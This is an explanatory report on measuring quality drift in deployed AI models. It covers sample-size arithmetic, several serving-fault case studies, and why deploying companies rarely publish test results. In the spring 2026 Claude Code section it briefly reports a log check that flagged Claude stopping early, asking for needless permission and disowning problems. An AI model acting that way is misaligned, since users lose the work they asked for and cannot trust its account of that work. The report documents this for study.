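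Even if a model's name always refers to the same trained model, the servers, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) and the effort level can change. In June 2026, a Japanese user noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes got worse for a while and then recovered. The user's report, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, found too little evidence that Anthropic had swapped the model, but the servers, system prompt or effort level could have changed.

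A small daily test can easily miss a fault in serving the model that affects only some requests. A live comparison with a held-back group of users is more useful. Larkfield, the invented support company, could send a random 10% of its conversations to the same model through a different cloud service. If the success rate falls only in the main group, the fault is probably in the main route. If it falls in both groups, Larkfield's customers may have started asking harder questions, or the model may have changed.

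Some faults can be detected without statistics because requests fail outright. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found the cause of a rise in errors from Claude Fable 5.2, and it deployed a fix six minutes later (*Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Slight declines in answer quality are harder to detect because software can't count them as easily as it counts errors.

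### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose Larkfield wants to detect a fall in its success rate from 80% to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power). The number of tasks it needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* ÷ *d*²

The two numbers in brackets are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The size of the fall is *d*, here 0.05, and *V* is the amount of random variation that each task adds to the comparison.

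If Larkfield gives each version a different random sample of tasks, *V* is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.3475. Larkfield then needs about 1,090 tasks for each version.

A company needs far fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones, because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Only the tasks whose results change affect the comparison. Suppose 8% of tasks newly fail and 3% newly pass, which again makes a net fall of five points. *V* is then 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05², or 0.1075, and about 340 tasks are enough, for a total of 680 runs instead of 2,180.

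The numbers grow quickly as the fall gets smaller. The last column below assumes that 11% of tasks change their result in every case.

| Fall in success rate | Separate samples, tasks per version | Same tasks on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 80 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 340 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,900 | 950 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 8,600 |

Larkfield's 300 offline tasks are therefore nearly enough. If Larkfield ran the same 300 on both versions, it would detect a five-point fall about 75% of the time. If it used a different 300 for each version, it would detect the same fall only about 31% of the time.

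Live tests can't use the method that needs fewer cases, since each conversation goes to only one model. In Larkfield's A/B test, the old model resolved 58% of conversations and the new one 60%. If each model handled 4,000 conversations, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.2 points, so the apparent gain could be due to chance. Larkfield would need more traffic to know whether the new model resolved more conversations. The test did show that something was wrong, because reopened conversations rose from 6% to 10%, which is much too large a change to be due to chance.

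A small firm with 80 tasks can reliably detect a fall in quality only if it is at least ten points, and customers may report a fall that large before the tests reveal it. Running each task several times averages out some of the model's randomness, but the firm learns less about refunds in general from five attempts at one refund request than from one attempt at each of five requests.

Daily testing can miss real drops in quality because each day's sample is small. Marginlab, a public tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's score has to move by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and to 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400 tasks. Even then, a real drop as large as the threshold would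 go undetected about half the time.

Anyone who tests every day will also get false alarms. At the 5% level, a year of daily tests on an unchanged model would produce about 18 significant results. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots a 90% confidence interval for each day, and nine or ten of the 95 would miss the true rate by chance. People who looked only at the worst days could easily find support for a rumour that the model had got worse.

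### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this a public issue, and its scoring problems are still instructive. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Some users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the study seemed to prove them right. Confino (2023) reported in *Over just a few months* that the share of correct answers to a simple mathematical question had fallen from 98% to 2%.

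In the test, GPT-4 had to say whether a given number was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the March version appeared far more accurate. When they tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023).

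The paper's abstract now gives 84% for March and 51% for June on telling prime numbers from composite ones. A model that always answered "prime" could not reach 84% unless most of the numbers were prime, so some of the decline may have been real. Either way, it was far smaller than the headlines suggested. GPT-3.5 did much better on the same task in June than in March.

The study's results on code had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that would run without editing dropped by more than 40%, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported Narayanan's objection that some answers failed only because GPT-4 had added an explanation around the code. The code itself might have been just as good.

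In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed a lot, which is weak evidence that it had lost any capability. Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

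For a deployer, though, a change in behaviour alone can be a problem. If a company's software automatically runs code written by the model, it will break when the model adds a friendly sentence above the code. Narayanan and Kapoor noted on their site AI Snake Oil that OpenAI offered fixed snapshots of its models but kept them for only a few months, after which developers had to update.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the same version's answers changed when it was asked the same questions again, which many later comparisons don't do. The rate was 2.8% in one case and 7.0% in another. If reruns changed 7% of Larkfield's results, about 24 of 340 tasks would switch between pass and fail with no new model. Larkfield should therefore compare how many tasks newly fail with how many newly pass. If 27 newly fail and only ten newly pass, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split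 that uneven would occur less than once in 100 comparisons of equally good versions.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Three separate bugs caused the problem, which at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Willison (2025) reports in *Anthropic status* that an earlier fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

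The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made this misrouting far more common. By 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial restatement of Anthropic's engineering report. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

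The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in late August.

The routing bug would have been hard for a deployer to detect at first. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouted requests succeeded 40% of the time instead of 80%. On 5 August, the overall success rate would have fallen by about a third of a percentage point, and a deployer would have needed nearly 250,000 conversations from before the change and as many from after it to detect the drop. On 31 August, the rate would have fallen by 6.4 points, and about 680 conversations from each period would have been enough.

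A company could have located the fault by keeping a held-back group on another cloud service. On Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, the bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A company that split its traffic between Anthropic and Bedrock would have seen quality fall in the Anthropic group at the end of August and stay much the same in the Bedrock group.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Detailed reports from users helped the company isolate the bugs, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). Public leaderboards were unlikely to help, since a score from a model's launch can't reflect a fault that starts months later. Anthropic promised more sensitive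 tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, after launching a new model for it on 15 September 2025. Its own usage and main product statistics showed no obvious problem, but it assigned a team to look for one full-time. All employees switched to the set-up that customers used, and the engineers removed more than 60 internal settings so that fewer things could be wrong. They also improved the feedback command so that they could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it.

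In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that OpenAI's team had found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug also made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in less than 0.25% of sessions.

The investigation also supported a different explanation, that people were using Codex differently. They were connecting more outside tools to it, and more of their sessions ran so long that Codex had to replace the earlier conversation with a summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. These users could therefore have seen Codex do worse even if the model had not changed.

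But the team had missed a problem caused by a security measure in a Codex release of 1 October. The measure removed certain settings from the programs Codex started. This made no difference to most people, but for some who did heavy numerical work, those programs could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones without warning.

The user johnzfitch, who traced the problem in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, reported it on 8 January 2026 with a short demonstration that anyone could run. OpenAI fixed it the next day and thanked the user in its release notes. The fix cut the time for the demonstration's calculation from 2.7 seconds to 0.24 seconds. Users had complained for three months that Codex felt slow, but complaints like these don't identify the cause.

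### Claude Code in spring 2026

The most detailed public case began in March 2026, when Claude Code users reported that the product had got worse. The symptoms varied so widely that the complaints seemed contradictory, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, who directs AMD's AI group, published an analysis of her own logs, which covered 6,852 Claude sessions and 234,760 tool calls (individual actions, such as opening a file). The number of times Claude read code before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which took its figures from The Register. Laurenzo also had an automatic check that detected when Claude stopped too early, asked for needless permission or disowned a problem. The check had never gone off before 8 March, but it went off an average of ten times a day for the rest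 of the month.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed part of Laurenzo's analysis, which had found that Claude's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. Claude Code had recently stopped displaying the model's reasoning, and the saved logs omitted it too, so an analyst could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But Cherny confirmed that Claude had been setting the length of its own thinking since 9 February, and that Anthropic had lowered the default effort level from high to medium in early March. He said the company had evaluated both changes carefully.

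Cherny's objection is good, but it doesn't explain all of Laurenzo's results. The log records each time Claude opens a file, whether or not Claude displays its reasoning. The warnings also began within days of the cut in effort. That timing suggests the cut may have caused them, though the logs of one group of engineers can't prove it.

On 23 April, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company attributed the complaints to three separate changes.

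| Dates | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium to reduce long waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction told Claude to keep its messages short | One test of coding quality fell by 3% |

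Only the bug was an accident. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but it made medium effort the default knowing from its own tests that the results were slightly worse, because it judged that the extra speed was worth it. It explained the change in a message inside the product, but evidently not everyone saw it. One programmer replied to Cherny that they had learned of the change only after the quality collapsed, and had lost about a day's work.

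Anthropic's own tests had missed all this for several reasons. Many employees weren't using the public build of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from engineers who tried to reproduce it. The instruction to be brief had passed weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, revealed the 3% fall. If that means a fall of three percentage points from 80%, the table of sample sizes suggests Anthropic would need about 950 tasks to detect it reliably.

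Public benchmarks were unlikely to find these problems. None of the changes affected Anthropic's API, so they would not have shown up in a benchmark that called the model directly or in Larkfield's chatbot. A tracker that ran Claude Code might have detected the lower effort. It would probably have missed the bug, because its designers would have had no reason to leave a session idle for an hour. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce, and mentions no outside benchmark or tracker.

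The delay hurt Anthropic. Some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and users complained that its response left them feeling "gaslit" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had fixed the first two problems by the time *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the anger on 14 April. The company introduced the third problem on 16 April.

### Changes in users, and what pooling would add

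People also complain when nothing about the model has changed. In replies to a forum comment by turnsout, one participant suggested that programmers who gave Claude "the same task" might be giving it a codebase with another month of development. They might also have stopped including helpful hints as they grew more confident, or come to expect more. Laurenzo called her group's work very consistent, but its code presumably grew too. METR's comparison of Claude Code users before and after a release has the same problem because users chose the tasks.

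Programmers can rule out most other explanations for a model's apparent decline by keeping a copy of an old project. If a programmer saves the code, request and settings from a job that went well in February, and the model repeatedly fails the same job in April, neither higher expectations nor a bigger codebase can explain the failures. But few programmers save a job before they have a reason to complain.

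Results from several companies would also help rule out changes in customers' questions and chance as explanations for a fall. Larkfield's customers might ask harder questions in December, but a law firm's questions and a hospital's would be unlikely to change on the same day. Suppose 20 companies each tested an unchanged model every day at the 5% significance level. On average, one would see a significant change each day by chance, but five or more would see one on the same day only about once a year. If five reported a fall on the same morning, the provider would have good reason to investigate at once.

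Pooling also makes up for small samples. If 28 companies each ran 50 tasks a day, together they would run as many in one day as Marginlab does in four weeks. They could then detect a general fall of two or three points almost immediately. Tasks from the same company tend to be similar, though, so the gain in precision would be somewhat smaller than from the same number of unrelated tasks.

A single average would hide changes in opposite directions. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 got worse at the prime-number test but better at questions that required it to combine several facts. The companies would therefore have to report results by type of task. Even then, their tests would miss a fault that appears only after an hour's pause, unless a test included that pause.

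## Why companies keep their results private

Companies keep most of their test results private because publishing takes time, exposes their weaknesses, and mostly benefits others. Their contracts with model providers are a smaller obstacle. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main business agreements don't ban publishing test results, but the large cloud companies attach conditions that could force a company to reveal its test along with its score.

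### A good test takes work and is easy to spoil

A test set drawn from a company's real work helps it pick the right model before its rivals do, and it can be expensive to build. The open-source developers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks for Cognition spent more than 6,000 hours on them in total, or about three years of full-time work for one person. The 300 tasks at Larkfield, the invented support company, came from old conversations and cost much less, but they show which situations its chatbot has to get right, and a competitor could use them to fix the same faults in its own chatbot before any customers were disappointed.

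This is a good reason to hide the tasks but a weaker one to hide the scores. A rival that read that a new model passed 86% of Larkfield's tasks would learn only that the model was worth trying, and Larkfield might lose a few weeks' lead. Larkfield could avoid that loss by publishing three months later, when its rivals would probably have tested the model themselves. The delay would make the results useless for catching a current fault but would hardly matter to someone studying progress over several years.

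Usage data gives away more than a table of pass rates, because a competitor can train a model on it. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes how Berkeley researchers trained an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. For about $300, they reached roughly 90% of the performance of a leading OpenAI model. Nicholas argues for giving researchers more access to usage data, but he excludes business-to-business services because of the trade secrets involved.

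Published tasks can also end up in a model's training data. Bansal and Maini (2024) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that the questions in two popular benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, came from contests and practice exams available online, so models trained on web text had probably seen some of them. Models that scored well on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did significantly worse when researchers altered the questions. Keeping tasks private reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as Cursor found with Grok 4.5.

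Larkfield has to send its tasks to a provider every time it tests a model, but the providers' terms limit how that material can be used. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid Anthropic to train models on what business customers send it, and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* requires the customer's explicit consent before OpenAI uses such material to improve its services. If the providers keep to these terms, Larkfield can run the same test on successive models, but it would lose that protection if it published the tasks.

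### Alarming customers

Nicholas lists reputation among the reasons AI companies withhold data, since researchers might find that a product works less well than its maker promised. Deployers have the same worry, and no company wants to publish first. If Larkfield announces that 10% of its resolved conversations reopen, a shop choosing a chatbot may prefer a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's true rate is 15%.

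A company can reduce this risk by reporting on the model instead of its own product. When Walker published ZeroPath's test of Claude Opus 4.6, the low detection rates reflected more on the model than on the scanner that ZeroPath sells. Larkfield could also publish only the difference between two versions, such as a five-point rise in the percentage of its tasks that the new model passed. A nervous customer would learn little from this about how often the chatbot fails, but it would be useful to somebody measuring progress. A reader would still want to know whether the score rose from 50% or from 94%, because a model near the top has little room to improve.

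### Contracts with the deployer's own customers

Larkfield's conversations belong partly to the shops it serves, and its contracts with those shops may restrict what it can do with the records. Under Anthropic's terms with its own customers, for example, each side may use the other's confidential information only to carry out the contract, and may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need it. If Larkfield had promised its shops the same, it could not give their conversations to an outside researcher.

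OpenAI's wording would restrict Larkfield even more. If Larkfield had promised not to use the shops' material to improve its service without their consent, it would arguably need their permission just to build its offline test.

A pass rate contains none of a customer's words, so it is much easier to share than a transcript. A cautious lawyer might still object that Larkfield calculated it from confidential records. Larkfield could ask for permission in future contracts, or write new tasks that imitate the old ones, with an invented customer and parcel and a payment system that returns a real error. These tasks would be somewhat less odd than real complaints, but Larkfield would be free to show them to anyone it trusted.

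The provider cannot always supply the missing evidence. Nicholas notes that many AI services let certain business customers choose a setting that stops the provider from keeping any of their data. In those cases, the deployer may have the only record of what happened.

### Depending on the provider

A model's supplier sets the prices a deployer pays and decides whether the deployer can try the next model early. Anthropic can end its standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. The same contract commits customers to consider "in good faith" any request for a public quotation about why they use Claude. Neither term forbids criticism, but a company that has built its product on one model would have good reason to avoid criticizing the supplier publicly.

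It is hard to tell how often this keeps companies quiet, because a company that censors itself leaves no evidence. ZeroPath's experience is mildly reassuring, since the company went on using OpenAI's models and testing Anthropic's after Valentine's essay dismissed most of the new models. But ZeroPath was writing about models that anyone could buy. A company that receives models weeks before its competitors has more to lose, which is one more reason to give less weight to the praise in launch announcements.

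It would help if Larkfield published results for every major model a month after release, because no provider could then take a bad score as a personal attack. Cursor does something close to this, and Anthropic has praised its neutrality.

### Staff time

The computing is cheap. Staff time is the larger cost, as Anthropic found in its pilot with outside researchers.

Larkfield runs its tests anyway, so publishing would add only the work of explaining the grading, removing customers' details, getting a lawyer's approval and answering complaints from whoever scored badly. If that takes a week of staff time per model, a large company would barely notice, but a start-up with ten employees that tests a new model every month would lose 12 weeks of work a year. A standard form would reduce the work considerably, since most of the explanation would be the same each time.

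### The database companies' ban on benchmarks

Software companies have banned customers from publishing test results before. In 1982, David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a database benchmark with his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill and published the results for several products. Oracle's database was very slow. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, reports DeWitt's recollection that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university refused. Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database* adds that Michael Stonebraker, co-creator of the rival database Ingres, also called to complain.

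Database companies soon began to forbid customers to publish performance figures, using contract terms now called DeWitt clauses. DeWitt told Dyck, who tested databases for a trade magazine, that IBM was an exception. Dyck thought the bans had hurt the products, because faults that nobody could publicise were harder to find and fix.

Some companies have since changed their minds. In *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), the data company Databricks announced that it was dropping its ban and urged the rest of the industry to follow. Its competitor Snowflake soon made a similar change, according to Cube. But Dicken finds in *Transparency in benchmarking*, written for the database company PlanetScale, that many cloud companies still restrict comparisons. Google Maps' terms, as copied by the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas, forbid customers even to compare its programming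 interfaces with another product without Google's written consent.

### What AI contracts allow

The leading AI companies have not copied the strictest of these bans in their main business terms. Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's services agreement contain no clause on benchmarks. Conditions on publishing test results come mostly from the cloud companies through which many businesses buy access to models. The *Service Terms* of AWS, Amazon's cloud division (updated May 2026), and those of Google Cloud both allow customers to publish test results if they include everything needed to repeat the test. The customer must also let the cloud company test the customer's products and publish the results.

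| Company | Publishing tests of released services | Tests of services still in preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No clause on benchmarks | General confidentiality rules may apply |
| OpenAI | No clause on benchmarks, but a customer needs permission to make public statements about its relationship with OpenAI | General confidentiality rules may apply |
| AWS | Allowed if others can repeat the test and AWS may test the customer's products | Confidential, and for the customer's internal evaluation only |
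| Google Cloud | Allowed on similar conditions, but the customer must run the test itself | No separate secrecy rule |

Requiring that others be able to repeat a test makes sense for databases, because it prevents a company from rigging a comparison and hiding how. For AI models, the requirement conflicts with the need to keep the tasks out of training data. If Larkfield uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, it probably cannot publish its 86% pass rate without also publishing the 300 tasks. This condition does not apply if it buys the same model directly from Anthropic.

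Google does not allow a third party to run the tests, so a company could not invite an evaluator such as METR to test its Google-hosted product. The company would have to run the test itself while the evaluator watched, and even then, Google might object if the evaluator published the figures. Google's terms used to be stricter. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes an earlier version that required customers to get Google's written consent before publishing anything.

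The right to test the customer in return could also discourage small companies. Small Datum (2020), a database blog, raised the possibility that AWS's version would let Amazon publish tests of competitors' products even when those competitors had banned benchmarks. It compared this to copyleft, which requires people who share a modified version of free software to grant others the same freedoms. The arrangement seems fair between Amazon and Microsoft, but if Larkfield published one table, a much larger company would gain the right to publish tests of Larkfield's chatbot.

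OpenAI's rule about public statements is ambiguous. If Larkfield announced that an OpenAI model had passed 86% of its tasks, it would also reveal that it was a customer, so a careful company would ask for permission first. The rule comes from the May 2025 version of the agreement, which OpenAI updated that December, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Under the May version, a signed order form overrides the standard terms, so large customers may have agreed to restrictions that outsiders can't see.

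The rules for unreleased products are stricter. AWS treats even the existence of a preview service as confidential, and xAI also offers its test features in confidence. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, state that its previews exist "to allow testing and evaluation" and include no special secrecy rule. However, its main agreement protects any information a customer should reasonably understand to be confidential. A company with early access may therefore have the most timely results but the least freedom to publish them. It can usually solve this by running the test again once the model is on sale.

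### Competition law

Competing companies also have to be careful about exchanging information privately. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors tell one another what they plan to charge, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of price-fixing, or find that the exchange itself harmed competition. Courts usually weigh the harm against the benefits, so a company cannot always know in advance whether an exchange is lawful.

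In 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge surveys of health care prices and wages that fell within a "safety zone". A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, none of them could account for more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible to work out an individual provider's figures. Lawyers in other industries came to rely on the same conditions, which served as a rule of thumb for many years.

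The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Justice Department officials argued that modern software could extract valuable information even from old or combined data. The withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal, but it removed an assurance that company lawyers had found useful. Lawyers who are unsure often advise clients not to take part.

The risk from sharing model test results is probably small. Larkfield and its competitors can all buy the same models, and if they learn which one handles refunds best, their customers get better service. Competitors also learn much less about a company's plans from its pass rates than from its prices. Some results are more sensitive, though. If a support company charges for each conversation its chatbot resolves, competitors can learn a lot about its revenue from its resolution rate. Sharing discounts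 from providers would be riskier still, and so would agreeing to stop buying a particular model. The companies should keep those subjects out of any exchange and each decide independently which model to use.

A survey that waited three months to meet the old conditions would have started reporting Claude Code's problems of March 2026 in June, well after Anthropic had fixed them. The wait would hardly matter for an annual measure of progress. The 25% limit could be harder to meet, because one large company might supply 2,000 of a pool's 5,000 tasks. The organisers could, however, give each company equal weight. Including companies from different industries would reduce the legal risk further, since a law firm and a hospital do not compete for the same customers.

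### Why customers don't treat silence as bad news

Economic theory suggests that companies should reveal their quality voluntarily. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why. Suppose that companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers pay according to the quality they expect. Each company knows its own score and can withhold it but cannot lie about it.

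Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every company stays silent, customers expect the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent companies lie between 0 and 50 and expect 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the expected quality of a silent company falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only the worst company has no reason to publish.

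Now suppose that publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points of quality. Let *t* be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and silence. Companies below *t* stay silent, and since their scores are spread evenly, customers expect *t*/2 from them. At the threshold, the two choices are worth the same:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Companies that score below 20 don't publish their results, and customers value them at 10. A company that scores 19 would get only 9 after the cost of publishing, so it is better off not publishing.

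On this account, four companies in five should publish. In reality, very few deployers do. The likeliest reason is that a deployer's test result is mostly about someone else's model. If Larkfield shows that a new model is excellent, its rivals can buy the model the next day, and a shop has little reason to pay Larkfield more. Let *b* be the share of the score's value that the deployer keeps. The threshold then becomes

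*t* = 2 × cost ÷ *b*.

With a cost of 10, silence spreads quickly as the deployer's share falls:

| Share of the value the deployer keeps | Companies that stay silent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | All of them |

The rest of the value goes to the model's provider, rival deployers choosing a model, and researchers and forecasters who want to know how fast AI is improving, none of whom pay Larkfield for it.

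The few companies that do publish fit this explanation fairly well. XBOW could credit its own platform for GPT-5's gains, and Cursor gets attention from a benchmark that carries its name, so both keep an unusually large share of the value. ZeroPath is a partial exception because Valentine's essay put the company's reputation at risk, although it also brought publicity.

The theory also assumes that customers know a company has a result to hide. Many companies never test their models properly. Imagine 200 companies, of which only half have run a test, and suppose that publishing is free. The 100 untested companies have an average quality of 50. If those with results below *t* stay silent, the average quality of all the silent companies is

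(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) ÷ (100 + *t*).

Setting this equal to *t* gives a threshold of about 41. A company that scored 40 can therefore stay silent and look the same as companies that never ran a test, even though publishing would cost it nothing.

Real companies also have more than one number, so they can publish only the flattering ones. A customer who had never heard of reopened tickets would not notice that Larkfield had left them out. If customers expected the same few figures from every support company, they would be more likely to treat a missing one as bad news.

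### What providers offer in return

Companies do share private results with model providers, which can offer something in return. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also released Evals, a public framework for writing tests, and promised priority access to the model for developers who contributed especially good tests. In 2025, it offered some API customers free daily usage if they let it use their requests and the model's answers. It also ran a limited number of tests for free if customers shared them.

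Providers can use much of what customers tell them without paying for it. OpenAI's agreement lets it use feedback "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic's terms give it similar freedom. AWS owns whatever customers observe while testing its preview services.

Sharing results with the provider can still be worthwhile for a deployer. If Larkfield tells its provider that the new model promises refunds after a payment error, the next model may be better at what Larkfield needs. The provider can also fix a fault within days, and both companies have signed a confidentiality agreement. A researcher can offer Larkfield little more than a mention in a paper, and might find something embarrassing.

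These exchanges can make published results less trustworthy, even when nobody cheats. Bansal and Maini studied companies that both sell training data to model developers and rank the resulting models on private tests. They simulated two such companies, with GPT-4o standing in for the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of the other. GPT-4o and Claude each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both trained models on about 800 new questions.

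GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time. The ranking depended on the judge, although neither model had seen the test questions. Even if Claude's answers were better training material, that would not explain why the two judges disagreed by more than 11 points. Human staff would probably show a weaker effect, since they vary more than copies of one AI model do.

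Larkfield could create the same problem by giving its provider hundreds of graded conversations. The next model might learn to please Larkfield's graders and score well on its private test without getting better at customer support in general. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to model developers. A deployer that publishes scores could do the same, listing any credits, discounts, early access or shared data.

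Credits could also be used to pay companies to publish their results. In the model above, a deployer that keeps a quarter of the value and pays 10 to publish will do so only if it scores above 80. If a research funder covered 8 of the 10, the threshold would fall to 16, and most companies would publish. The funder would have to agree to the payment before anyone ran the test and pay the same whether the result was good or bad. Providers could help at almost no cost by promising early testers in writing that they may publish their full results on the day a model launches.

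## Ways to pool results without exposing the companies

A company that won't publish its test results under its own name may still agree to add them to a combined figure. Airlines and carmakers have done this for years. Carmakers have used their pool to measure how much a technology improved from one generation to the next, which is close to what researchers want to know about AI models. Companies that build products on AI models don't seem to have a similar pool.

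There are several ways to build such a pool, and they differ mainly in how much a company has to reveal and to whom.

| Design | What the company hands over | Who sees it | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common template | A standard form of test results | Everyone, or the pool's staff | Comparable figures | Companies choose their own tasks |
| Trusted intermediary | Detailed results or records | The intermediary's analysts | Combined figures, and a private comparison for each company | Needs money and a body that everyone trusts |
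| Secure sum | Random pieces of a number | Nobody sees the whole number | A total | Nobody can check the entries |
| Test sent to the data | Scores on someone else's test | The researcher | Scores from many sites | The company can read the test |
| User reports | Nothing | Whoever collects the reports | Patterns of complaint | No count of the exchanges that went well |

### Agreeing on what to report

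Suppose Larkfield, the invented support company, counts a conversation as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back within a week, while a rival counts it as soon as the customer stops typing. In Larkfield's A/B test, the new model would score 54% by the first definition and 60% by the second. If a pool averaged the two companies' figures, the result would partly reflect their different definitions.

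A common template settles the definitions in advance. For a version change, it might have fields for the exact names of both models, the kind of task, the number of tasks, how many newly failed or newly passed, and anything else that changed in the harness. Larkfield would share a page of numbers without the tasks themselves or anything its customers wrote.

Truong, Wang and colleagues defend this kind of partial secrecy in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They want a benchmark's content, such as its questions and answers, to be private, but its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does, to be public. The SAT, a US college admissions test, works roughly this way. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Larkfield could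 keep its refund tasks secret while publishing evidence that models that pass them leave fewer customers complaining a week later.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, has set out what AI companies could document after releasing a model. Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* describes four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on the effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. It divides these into 18 processes and rates how widely model providers had adopted them by November 2024. Providers scored "high" for explaining how users could send feedback, but "none" for building tools to share activity logs with trusted third parties and for systematically reporting incidents to a third party. Anthropic's 2026 pilot has since partly addressed the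 lack of log sharing, although the outside teams received combined results rather than logs.

Pratt and Tanjaya blame some of this on "finger-pointing" between model providers and the companies that build on their models, which have not agreed who is responsible. They suggest, among other things, writing data sharing into the contracts between the two. This could help with usage data, but their work focuses on providers and offers deployers little guidance on how to report test results.

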